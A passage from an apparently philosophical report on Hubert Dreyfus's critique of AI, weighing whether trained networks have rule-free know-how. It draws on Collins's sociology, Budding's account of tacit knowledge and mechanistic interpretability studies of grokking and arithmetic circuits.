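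This is good evidence that people can acquire a skill without remembering how they acquired it. Stuart Dreyfus also concludes that nobody can explain a model-free skill, even in principle, and suggests that System 0 is the cause of Heidegger's readiness-to-hand. The first conclusion doesn't follow from the skill being model-free. A model-free learner has no model of its surroundings, but it may still have a rule for acting. The actor learns a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, and a rule such as "brake when the light is red" is also a policy.

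Stuart Dreyfus also acknowledged that the method works only while what matters in the situation stays fixed. He knew of no detailed account of how the brain combines this kind of learning with shifts in what matters, like the outfielder's when a ball is going over his head. Yet such shifts were central to the brothers' own description of expertise.

### Using the records of human skill

A machine can also draw on skill through the records skilled people leave. Martin and Williams find an early example in the 700,000 grandmaster games available to Deep Blue. In the second game of its 1997 match with Kasparov, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from a book of openings its team had prepared by hand. It played the next eight from its automatic summary of the grandmasters' games, without any search. For the two moves after that, the summary gave a small bonus to moves grandmasters had played.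 Kasparov then played a move that wasn't in the recorded games, and Deep Blue could no longer use them.

Deep Blue could draw on moves that the players could not have fully explained, and Martin and Williams think that ChatGPT exploits human skill in a similar way. They suggest that Deep Blue's collection was something like an early language model, written in chess notation. The comparison makes sense, at least for the data. A letter of condolence, for example, shows its writer's tact without stating a rule for it, and language models train on enormous numbers of such texts.

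The Deep Blue example is misleading as an account of how trained networks work. Deep Blue looked up positions in a table, which Hubert Dreyfus said a network does not do. A language model also has to respond to sentences that nobody has written before, and a table is no help with those. Martin and Williams stress that Deep Blue handled its records by explicit rules, so the example shows that a rule-following machine can benefit from human know-how, not that a machine can have know-how without rules. They do not claim that ChatGPT has know-how without rules either. They prefer to say that the skill belongs to the person and the machine together, a combination they call an extended-mind cyborg.

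### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a much stronger claim about language models (LLMs). Cheng, a researcher at Tsinghua University and not the Cheng who wrote on McDowell, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some set of human-readable rules completely describes what a language model does on every input.
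2. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
3. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the language model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

The third step goes beyond its evidence. Experience shows that the rule sets people managed to write were weaker than language models, but the conclusion is about every rule set that anyone could ever write. Before Charles Bouton published the winning method for Nim, a game played with rows of matches, in 1901, a collection of the best players' maxims would probably have lost to a machine that played perfectly. Cheng's reasoning would then have implied that no readable rules could capture the machine's play, but Bouton's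 method does so in a few lines. If "expert system" means the programs of the 1980s, the second step is false, because a better rule set would not be equivalent to one of those programs. If it means any possible set of rules, nobody has shown that the third step is true.

Cheng replies that expert systems failed for a reason no further effort could overcome. He illustrates it with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox effortlessly. The best angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of earlier strokes. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and argues that separate IF-THEN rules cannot capture it, however many there are.

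But a system whose parts all affect one another can still have a short description. Every planet pulls on every other, and Newton's law of gravitation describes all of these pulls in one line. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the "discrete" human tools that always lose something, and compares them to copying an oil painting in mosaic, though he grants that smaller tiles give a better copy. A copy that nobody could tell from the original would keep whatever was valuable in it. Language models are also not strictly continuous, because they run on digital computers, which store each weight with a limited number of digits. There may be no short law for butchery or conversation, but showing that would take evidence about those activities.

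A sound proof would show only that rules leave out some of what a language model does, and that might include its mistakes. Rules also capture some plainly valuable abilities, such as arithmetic. The proof therefore would not establish that the valuable abilities are the same as the ones rules can't explain.

The history supports the more modest claim that experts have a great deal of skill they cannot describe when asked, as Dreyfus had said. Decades of interviewing experts produced programs that could do far less than networks trained on examples. This history is much weaker evidence about what researchers might find by examining a network directly, since the builders of expert systems could not examine the brains of the people they interviewed.

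### Polanyi's revenge and Polanyi's heirs

In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati used the phrase "Polanyi's revenge" to describe how AI researchers, after learning from examples had succeeded, began to refuse explicit knowledge even where people had it. One team trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although the puzzle's rules are simple. Kambhampati compares this to a new employee who won't be told the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching. Cheng misreports the phrase as Kambhampati's description of the failure of expert systems. Kambhampati did agree that Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" explains why early AI did badly at recognising faces and voices, and why learning from examples worked better.

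He accepts the case for tacit knowledge in perception but disagrees with Cheng about where the value lies. He thinks civilisation advanced by making knowledge explicit, and that systems which share no explicit knowledge with us are harder to check. He mentions a commercial system for detecting melanoma that was easily misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles. A doctor could have explained in one sentence that the ink should be ignored.

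Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, calls recent progress in AI a strong validation of Polanyi's insights and argues that networks are better models of both language use and bodily habits. However, a network can model a habit well without having it, and Lowney still uses Polanyi's account to distinguish living things from machines.

According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive because nobody could turn the skill into explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, which counts against his claim about computers. But the taxis rely heavily on trained networks, so he may still have been right that nobody could write the instructions.

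*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes tacit knowledge as a possible causal explanation of what language models do. This is more favourable to the idea that the models know something, but it does not necessarily support Dreyfus, because tacit knowledge that causes behaviour could consist of unstated rules, like those Chomsky attributed to speakers of a language.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that we should not attribute any knowledge to the models, because they inherit their apparent competence from the people who wrote their training text. But chess masters also inherit a great deal from recorded games, and we usually still credit them with skill. The objection does not apply to TD-Gammon, which learned by playing itself, without human games. Language models fall somewhere in between, because they first train on human writing and many then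 train on the results of their own attempts.

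## The case that trained networks lack the know-how Dreyfus described

In the 2002 paper that compares networks to the intentional arc, Hubert Dreyfus argued that a network without a body would learn the wrong lessons from its examples, so doing without written rules would not be enough to make it skilled.

### Similar in what respect?

The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus remarked in 1988 that such questions on intelligence tests always have more than one answer, though most people agree on which is reasonable. A network faces the same ambiguity with any set of examples. Suppose that every hardwood board in its training is dark and every softwood board is pale. It is then given a piece of pine stained brown, and recommends a pilot hole, as it would for hardwood. The trainer will say that the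 network failed to generalise. On Dreyfus's view, one could equally say that it had been sorting boards by colour all along. Boards resemble and differ from each other in countless ways, and the examples alone do not settle which ones matter. The melanoma system that surgical ink misled may have gone wrong in this way.

Designers can avoid the problem by limiting the generalisations a network can learn. With enough examples, only one permitted generalisation will fit. The Dreyfus brothers objected that such a network shows its designer's intelligence about one context and lacks the common sense to adapt to another.

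People face the same problem, yet they mostly generalise alike. Dreyfus gave three reasons, all to do with the body. First, the structure of the brain limits how people can respond to what they perceive. Second, the body affects which things they meet early and often. A child often meets objects within reach, so the child readily sees objects as similar if they can be grasped in the same way. Third, the body determines what counts as success. When a network is trained by reward, a researcher decides what to reward, whereas a living creature learns to group together the situations and responses that bring it satisfaction. Dreyfus explained this by the tendency towards maximal grip.

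A network without a body has no up or down and no front or back. Moving forwards is no easier for it than moving backwards, and it has no feelings about failing. Dreyfus thought such a network would almost certainly miss the similarities people see and strike us as "hopelessly stupid".

The argument does not establish this conclusion. Dreyfus said the three constraints "may be all that is needed" to explain why people generalise alike. Even if he was right, something else might make a network generalise as people do.

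### Why the forecast failed

Language models have no bodies, but they hold sensible conversations on almost any subject, and agents built on them carry out long tasks on computers. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, revisit Dreyfus's arguments in light of systems that handle text and images at human level. Shakeri (2026) defends the Heideggerian critique in *The Metaphysics We Train*, but grants that the engineering has succeeded.

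Language models sometimes treat the wrong things as similar. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, discuss variations on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant then doubles her chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining door. This answer is so famous that models have given it even when the puzzle has been changed to make it absurd, as it would be if the doors were glass and she had already picked the car. Collins and Thorne invented a new variation, and a panel of models answered it very differently from a panel of people. Dreyfus expected disembodied networks to make this sort of mistake routinely, but people now have to search for examples.

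One explanation for the success is that human writing already reflects what people treat as similar. People write about handles, stairs and hot stoves as they do because they have hands, legs and skin. A network that learns which words go with "handle" therefore learns something about what hands can grip. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, calls this implicit supervision, because the network finds the pattern but people put it there. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly compares large models to writing and print, which give people access to information that others have created. On this explanation, a network would get second-hand from text what Dreyfus thought each learner had to get from its own encounters with the world.

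Training on human preferences may supply a standard of success. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, people rank several of its answers to the same question. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. The chatbot learns from human satisfaction without having any of its own. But this training can explain only part of the chatbot's success, because the model had already learned to write fluent English and translate between languages from text alone.

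Dreyfus could accept both explanations and still hold that the similarities people see come from having human bodies. But he would have to give up the claim that every learner needs such a body of its own, which one of his opponents had been urging him to do for years.

### Bodies or company?

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, agreed with Dreyfus that the human body has shaped human life and language. But in *The New Orthodoxy* (2008), he argued that an individual can acquire the language with very little of that body, provided she lives among people who speak it. He compared this to the way a rabbit that has lost two legs can still father a perfectly formed rabbit.

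Collins's evidence came from imitation games, in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which of them is pretending. Colour-blind people, having heard others talk about colour all their lives, passed as people with normal colour vision. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist when real ones questioned him. These results show that talk can make up for a missing ability, but not that someone could manage without a body, since everyone who took part had grown up with one. The philosopher Evan Selinger pressed Collins on this point. Collins (2008) answered in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* that a machine would need at most a minimal body, and that how minimal was "still being worked out".

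Language models are a much harder test of Collins's view than colour-blindness, and as far as fluency goes, they support it. Those who think the body is essential can still argue that people acquire even abstract thought through it. The Philosopher's *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* describes the view that people could never have imagined complex geometrical constructions without a bodily grasp of orientation and gesture. That may be true of people, but a machine need not learn geometry the same way.

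Collins's forecasts have not done much better than Dreyfus's. In 2008 he thought no foreseeable machine could edit well-chosen passages as competently as a person, because the machine would have to be embedded in society. His example was a sentence about a spell-checker that corrects "weerd processor" but not "world processor". A human editor leaves both phrases alone because she understands that the mistakes are deliberate. Chatbots now do this kind of editing routinely. Collins also distinguished balancing on a bicycle, which a machine can do with gyroscopes, from riding in traffic. Riding in traffic requires a grasp of local conventions that he thought no foreseeable machine could have, but driverless taxis now cope with traffic.

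In 2024 Collins revised his view. He accepted that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did, but argued that they miss its first stage. A small child learns from a few trusted people who always call the same thing by the same name, and Collins speculates that this is how the child gets the idea of truth. A language model starts with the internet, where every opinion is available. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had a wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books.

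This may explain why chatbots make things up, but there is little evidence for it. Collins offers no observations of children to support his account of how they learn about truth. He calls preference training a retrospective socialisation, which suggests that a model could acquire later what a child learns first. *More problems of large language models* (2026), which continues this line of work, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and gives an example of each. The examples show that the failures occur, but not how often or whether better socialisation would prevent them.

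Collins has a stronger argument about knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Many scientists who tried to build an early type of carbon dioxide laser from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This could work because it kept one of the wires short, though most of the builders may not have known that the length mattered. Scientists explained it in print only later. A system that learned only from text would have missed the trick until then, and new tricks of this kind keep appearing.

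Collins and Thorne apply the point to judging research. Collins once sent physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard method of detecting gravitational waves, and asked why they would not follow it up. They mentioned its style, its unfamiliar author and journal, and its resemblance to other cranky papers. The physicists had learned what to ignore largely through conversation, which language models do not hear. But some of these clues can also be found in print. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources alone. When they asked 18 models about vaccines and autism, all of them correctly answered that there is no link.

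They go too far in saying that models only seem to get cleverer because people have written more for them to draw on. AI systems have proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, and more human writing cannot explain that, though it might explain better answers to a well-known puzzle. The laser example shows that a model may lack access to some know-how, but a model that could watch the builders at work might acquire it.

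### Having something to lose

Another objection is that networks perform well but don't care how things turn out. John Haugeland, a philosopher who had studied under Dreyfus, wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Topos Institute, 2025). *Haugeland's Understanding* (2025) interprets this to mean that a system can't understand anything unless it cares and takes responsibility. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* holds that human intelligence is more than the ability to solve problems, because what people care about gives it direction.

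Dreyfus made the related claim that learners who stay emotionally detached stop improving. This is not true of every learner, since TD-Gammon improved without fearing defeat. The claim that caring is part of coping itself is harder to refute, because no performance, however good, could count against it. But for the same reason, we can't use it to predict what a system that doesn't care will be unable to do.

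Shakeri tries to connect the two by looking at the mathematics of language models. When a model processes a word, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier word a score s for relevance and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

A model processing the word "heavy" in "The carpenter dropped the hammer because it was heavy" might score "hammer" 2, "carpenter" 1 and "dropped" 0. If we ignore the other words, these scores become attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Shakeri accepts that this lets a model pick out what is relevant without a regress of rules, but objects that the weights always add up to 1, so everything that matters has to compete on a single scale. A person may have to commit herself to one of several choices that she cannot compare in this way. Shakeri concludes that a model can be 60 per cent confident in an interpretation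 but cannot recognise when a situation calls for commitment, or question the goals it was given.

The arithmetic does not support this conclusion. A description of a brain cell also mentions only quantities, and nobody infers from it that people cannot commit themselves. Chatbots also refuse some requests and tell some users that their question rests on a mistake. Training made them do so, but upbringing has much the same effect on people. Shakeri presents the comparison between Heidegger's concepts and the mathematics as an interpretation, not an identity, and an interpretation cannot show that a system is unable to do something.

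It is also unclear what having a stake would require. A network's trainers choose its reward, but a rabbit did not choose to need food either. If having a stake means that an agent will stop working unless it acts well, engineers could give a robot one by making it find its own electricity. Dreyfus might have replied that this is at best the kind of significance people share with animals. In a note to the 2007 paper, he set aside a further kind, which exists only for beings who take a stand on who they are. The objection that the robot would still not *mind* running down is about experience rather than stakes.

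### For whom does the hammer withdraw?

Dreyfus wrote that the user of a ready-to-hand tool experiences it as a call to act, and the response as making the situation better or worse. He criticised the game-playing program Pengi partly because its designers had not tried to capture this. If he is right about what "ready-to-hand" means, a tool can withdraw from awareness only for a user that has experience, so it could not do so for a network that experienced nothing, even if the network used the tool perfectly.

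The same reasoning counts against Shakeri's claim that attention mechanisms, because they calculate with measurable properties, treat words only as present-at-hand. A hammer is present-at-hand when someone contemplates it, and contemplating it is also a way of experiencing it. If a model has no world, as Shakeri says, then nothing is ready-to-hand or present-at-hand for it. Shakeri's proposal that we regard AI as equipment for people avoids this difficulty, since a chatbot can withdraw from its user's attention.

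None of this settles whether networks have experience. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers how we might talk about the consciousness of chatbots, which have no perception in the usual sense, can be paused at any moment, and in many cases remember nothing between conversations. The paper concludes that any self they had would be so strange that our language could barely describe it. Dreyfus's conclusion about tools therefore depends on whether networks have experience, and a network's skill with a tool is little evidence either way.

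Some writers still treat a chatbot's mistakes as evidence that it lacks experience. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that chatbots invent facts because they imitate the connections between words without having any existence of their own to ground them. But how much a chatbot invents depends on how its developers trained it and whether it can look things up, and neither gives it the kind of existence Heidegger had in mind.

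### Robots with tools

Dreyfus had already seen engineers try to give AI a body. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks of MIT built insect-like robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored model of the world. Dreyfus welcomed this approach but objected that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks then began building a humanoid robot called Cog, which was in a museum by 2007. Dreyfus attributed Cog's failure to the assumption that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. He quoted his brother's joke that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Collins thought Cog had failed because nobody had considered how to socialise it.

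Unlike Cog or the insects, a robot trained end to end uses a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements, with no hand-written plan in between. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, which cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes not included in its training. Its successor, π\*0.6, followed in November 2025 and could make espresso with a professional machine, fold laundry in people's homes and assemble cardboard boxes. It learned from demonstrations, from people who took over when it went wrong, and from its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, this last stage of training more than doubled how much work it finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

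This is real skill with equipment, and the robots respond to much more than fixed features, but they meet only part of Dreyfus's demand for a body. A robot's arms and cameras do affect what it encounters, as he thought a body should, but people choose most of the demonstrations and decide which attempts count as successes. The networks also start from models that have already learned from text and pictures, so their success does not show how much they could learn through a body without that earlier training. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers had asked for a humanlike body with human needs and emotions, one that could be injured. A robot can break its gripper, but nothing in its training requires it to feel pain when that happens.

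## Whether trained networks compute by rules nobody wrote

Training may have given networks rules that nobody wrote and nobody has read, although people who say that trained networks have know-how and people who deny it mostly agree that the networks follow no rules. If there are such rules, a chatbot has more in common with the old expert systems than Dreyfus expected. Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a network follows rules, so researchers look inside networks for circuits, which are sets of components that carry out an identifiable part of the computation.

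### Why arithmetic is not a rule of chess

Every trained network runs on a digital computer, which multiplies, adds and passes on numbers exactly as its program specifies. In that sense, every network follows rules. But a chess network and a translation network carry out the same kinds of multiplication and addition, so it is their weights, not these instructions, that make one good at chess and the other good at French.

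Dreyfus denied that chess experts follow rules about such things as undefended rooks and weakened kings. Someone could argue that a trained network's weights are themselves a rule, since writing them all out with instructions for multiplying would give a complete description that also produces the moves. But that description would refer only to numbers, so it isn't the kind of rule Dreyfus had in mind.

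Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, points out that a conventional computer can simulate a network and a network can simulate a conventional computer, so we learn little from knowing that one is running on the other. What matters is what the program's symbols stand for. In a program that simulates a network, they stand for the activity of units and the strengths of connections, not for the concepts people use to think about the task. The serious question is whether anything in the network corresponds to a rule about rooks or verbs and guides what the network does.

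### What it takes to know a rule tacitly

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed an answer in 1990. An expert system knows its rules explicitly, because a programmer can find them in its store. At the other extreme, a system's behaviour may merely fit a rule. Davies wanted something in between, which he called tacit knowledge. Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven, applies his account to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

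Her example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It has to meet three conditions to have tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is:

1. **Semantic description.** Its inputs and outputs stand for something, here towers and cities.
2. **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs share a pattern, a single mechanism inside the network deals with all of them. One mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and another handles every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate.
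3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs of the same kind share some physical property that brings the right mechanism into play.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers, but it would fail the second condition. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of two equivalent grammars guides a speaker. Davies can reply that an experimenter can interfere with the mechanism. Changing the mechanism for the Eiffel Tower should change every answer about the tower, whereas changing one memorised entry should change only one answer.

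The toy network that decides when to drill a pilot hole passes this test, because lowering its weight for hardwood lowers its output for every hardwood board. But a lookup table also sends every question through one mechanism, the one that does the looking up. So the shared mechanism must also match a particular pattern in the subject and not affect the answers to other questions.

Davies himself thought that standard networks would fail the third condition. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no identical property that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which may be enough to trigger the same mechanism. This seems fair, since the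 third condition matters only as a means of meeting the second. The argument then depends on whether a model meets the second condition, which only experiments can show.

Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of an early language model, GPT-J. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see what brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered weights there to give the model a new "fact", such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model's answers changed for paraphrases as well as the original sentence, but mostly stayed the same for other subjects. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, a model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

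The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes changed other facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. Budding accepts both points and calls the evidence preliminary. The evidence supports a shared mechanism more strongly than it supports any particular location for that mechanism.

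It is also evidence about facts, though Budding counts a represented fact as a kind of rule. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* distinguishes representations that aim to be true, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", from instructions that a system is supposed to follow, such as "drill a pilot hole in hardwood". Dreyfus never denied that people know facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower, so to test his view of skill, researchers need tasks in which the network has to work something out.

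### Two predictions from 1988

Smolensky expected researchers who looked for rules in networks to find only approximations. He accepted that a novice consciously applies rules stated in words, but thought that intuition works differently. In the kind of network he had in mind, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. One network of the time, which turned English verbs into the past tense, represented "go" through many small features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", rather than as a single item. Each connection between units acts as a soft constraint, which pushes towards one result but can be outweighed by other constraints.

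Such a network may behave almost as if it obeyed a hard rule, but Smolensky holds that a complete and exact description of what it does can generally be given only in numbers, at the level of the units. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) concludes that a theory made of rules describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour but does not explain it. The paper contrasts this case with a "rogue" model, in which some part of the system does embody the rules. In *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor*, Smolensky later started from the premise that symbols and grammars can describe important parts of *what* intuition computes, and asked how a network could compute it.

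In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus made the stronger claim that the features a network's units detect need not capture the structure of its subject. Their example was a network in which Geoffrey Hinton had encoded family relationships. Some of its hidden units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing anyone could name. From some random starting weights, the network seemed to learn without any obvious use of the features people use. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded that one can always invent a name for the set of inputs that turn a unit on and describe the unit as detecting that set. But if the network learned one more association, the interpretation of at least some units would have to change.

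The pilot-hole network shows what they meant. After two lessons, it had weights of 0.5 for a nail near the end and 0.25 for a thick nail, so it recommended drilling a softwood board with a thick nail near the end. Suppose its third lesson is a softwood board with a thin nail near the end, which needs no hole. The network's output is 0.5 and the right answer is 0, so the weight for "near the end" falls by half the difference, to 0.25. The output for the earlier board drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and the network no longer recommends drilling it. The apparent principle about the ends of boards depended on which boards the network was trained on.

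This does not show that the network had no rule before the third lesson. An apprentice also changes her rule when she learns of an exception, and nobody concludes that she never had one. The brothers' claim is more useful as a prediction. It implies that features found in a trained network will often be accidents of its training, and that a little more training will disturb them. Hardly anyone could test this in 1988, but researchers have since examined the inner workings of several networks.

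### A network that adds by turning dials

The most complete case is a network that does modular addition, which is addition on a circle. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a circle of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Nobody gave it a definition of addition. It soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it rather suddenly got nearly all the others right. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy grokking.

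By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on several dials at once. On a dial with frequency k, the number n sits at the angle w·n, where w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network adds their angles. It has only the sines and cosines of those angles to work with, so it relies on a formula from school trigonometry, and on a matching one for the sine:

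cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score, which it adds up over all the dials:

score(c) = sum of cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Only the right answer gives a whole number of turns on every dial.

The network that the researchers studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 55 + 71, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The ordinary sum is 126, which is 13 once we have gone round the circle. On the dial with frequency 14, the number 55 sits 92/113 of the way round and 71 sits 90/113 of the way round. Together they make 182/113, which is one full turn and another 69/113, exactly where 13 sits. If all five dials count equally, which is roughly but not exactly true of the network, the scores for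 the right answer and two wrong ones are:

| Frequency of dial | Answer 13 | Answer 14 | Answer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The first dial can hardly tell 21 from 13, but the others rule it out.

Nanda and colleagues checked that the formula guides the network and does not merely fit its answers. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, performance got much worse. When they kept only those five, performance improved, and the loss fell by 70 per cent. They also found that accuracy did not change when they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values calculated from sines and cosines of a single frequency.

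So the network follows a rule, in the sense this report uses. A teacher would give a different rule, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network's answers fit both rules, like the English of Quine's schoolboys, but only one rule guides the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* goes further and describes grokking as a move from rote memory to principled understanding. That may be too generous a description of a network that cannot even take the number 113 as an input.

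Smolensky's view fits this case badly. If the rule only approximated what produces the answers, replacing the network's output with the rule's should have made the answers worse. Instead, the network's departures from the rule were mostly noise.

The case also counts against Cheng's comparison of training language models to *wu*, the sudden insight that Chinese tradition says comes from long practice. According to Cheng, an apprentice performs correctly after the insight but cannot say how, just as a network performs correctly though nobody can interpret its weights. Grokking looks like such an insight from the outside, but people could describe the result in a few lines of trigonometry.

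The change inside the network was also gradual. The network memorised the training pairs in its first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric circuit gradually formed while scores on new pairs stayed poor. Then the network lost what it had memorised, and its scores on new pairs jumped. The training procedure included weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights and so favours solutions that work with small ones. The circuit needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

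The Dreyfus brothers' argument assumes that the network gets the additional example wrong. A network that has mastered addition modulo 113 already answers every problem correctly, so only a false example, such as 55 + 71 = 14 (the correct answer is 13), could disturb its features. Their argument is strongest for skills such as carpentry and conversation, where there is always more to learn.

### Different networks, different algorithms

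*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that networks trained on the same task can work in different ways. This suggests that the structure of a subject does not by itself determine what a network learns. Transformers trained on modular addition all arranged the numbers in circles, but then used one of two methods. One, called the Clock, adds angles, much as described above.

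The other method is called the Pizza, and it can be shown on an ordinary clock face. It uses the midpoint of the straight line between two numbers. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8, which crosses the face like a cut through a pizza, so the line gives the sum. The method fails for 5 and 11, which also add up to 4, because their midpoint is the exact centre, where all such lines cross. A network that works this way needs several dials, so that when one fails for a pair of numbers, others still work.

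Whether these count as two algorithms or one depends on how much detail we consider. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract method, which identifies the answer by combining several partial clues, none sufficient alone. The table of scores above is an example. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations. The networks all used circuits from the same family, but which circuits a given network learned, and in what order, were arbitrary.

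The brothers' prediction is therefore half right. The frequencies 14 and 35 do not reflect anything about addition, and another network would have used different ones. But the circles do reflect the structure of modular addition, in which counting past the largest number returns to zero.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) helps to explain when the circles appear. It reports that the way a language model divides numbers into tokens, the pieces of text it reads, determines whether it develops circular features when it learns addition from scratch. Suppose each token holds three digits. In 345,678 + 111,500, the last token of the answer is 178, because 678 + 500 is 1,178 and the thousand carries over. The model therefore has to do addition on a circle of 1,000 numbers, whether or not anyone intended it. If a whole number fits into one token, several strategies work equally well, and the features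 the model develops depend on chance and on the method used to adjust its weights.

*Assign and Add* (2026) found the circular method again in a model that has to combine arithmetic with another step. When the researchers posed the same addition in different forms, the activity in one circuit was much more similar than for randomly shuffled pairs. This is close to what Davies meant by a common mechanism. The inputs to the relevant units matched the predicted sums of cosines almost perfectly.

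The other half of the prediction concerns what happens to a rule when training continues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a circuit that generalises, with weight decay influencing which one prevails. This explanation predicted an effect that researchers then found and named ungrokking, in which a network that had generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. More training can therefore destroy a rule, as the brothers expected, though this takes prolonged training on too few examples rather than a single new example.

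The edits to GPT-J, a larger model, are closer to their thought experiment because each one teaches a single new association. Most other answers stayed the same, which is some evidence of stability, but Meng and colleagues checked the model's answers, not whether its internal features had kept their meaning.

Researchers often use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to pick out the features in a large model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained several of these on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Many of the features must therefore have depended partly on the autoencoder as well as on the language model.

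### Sums by rules of thumb

A chatbot that has picked up arithmetic from text is very different from a network trained only to add. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first identified the parts of the model that affect the answer by swapping in activity from a different problem and checking whether the answer changed. Together, these parts formed a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In the circuit's middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

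Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the result has a certain remainder. None of them does the subtraction, but together they could produce 158. Suppose one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, and a second raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. The numbers raised by both are 158, 168 and 178. If a third unit raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

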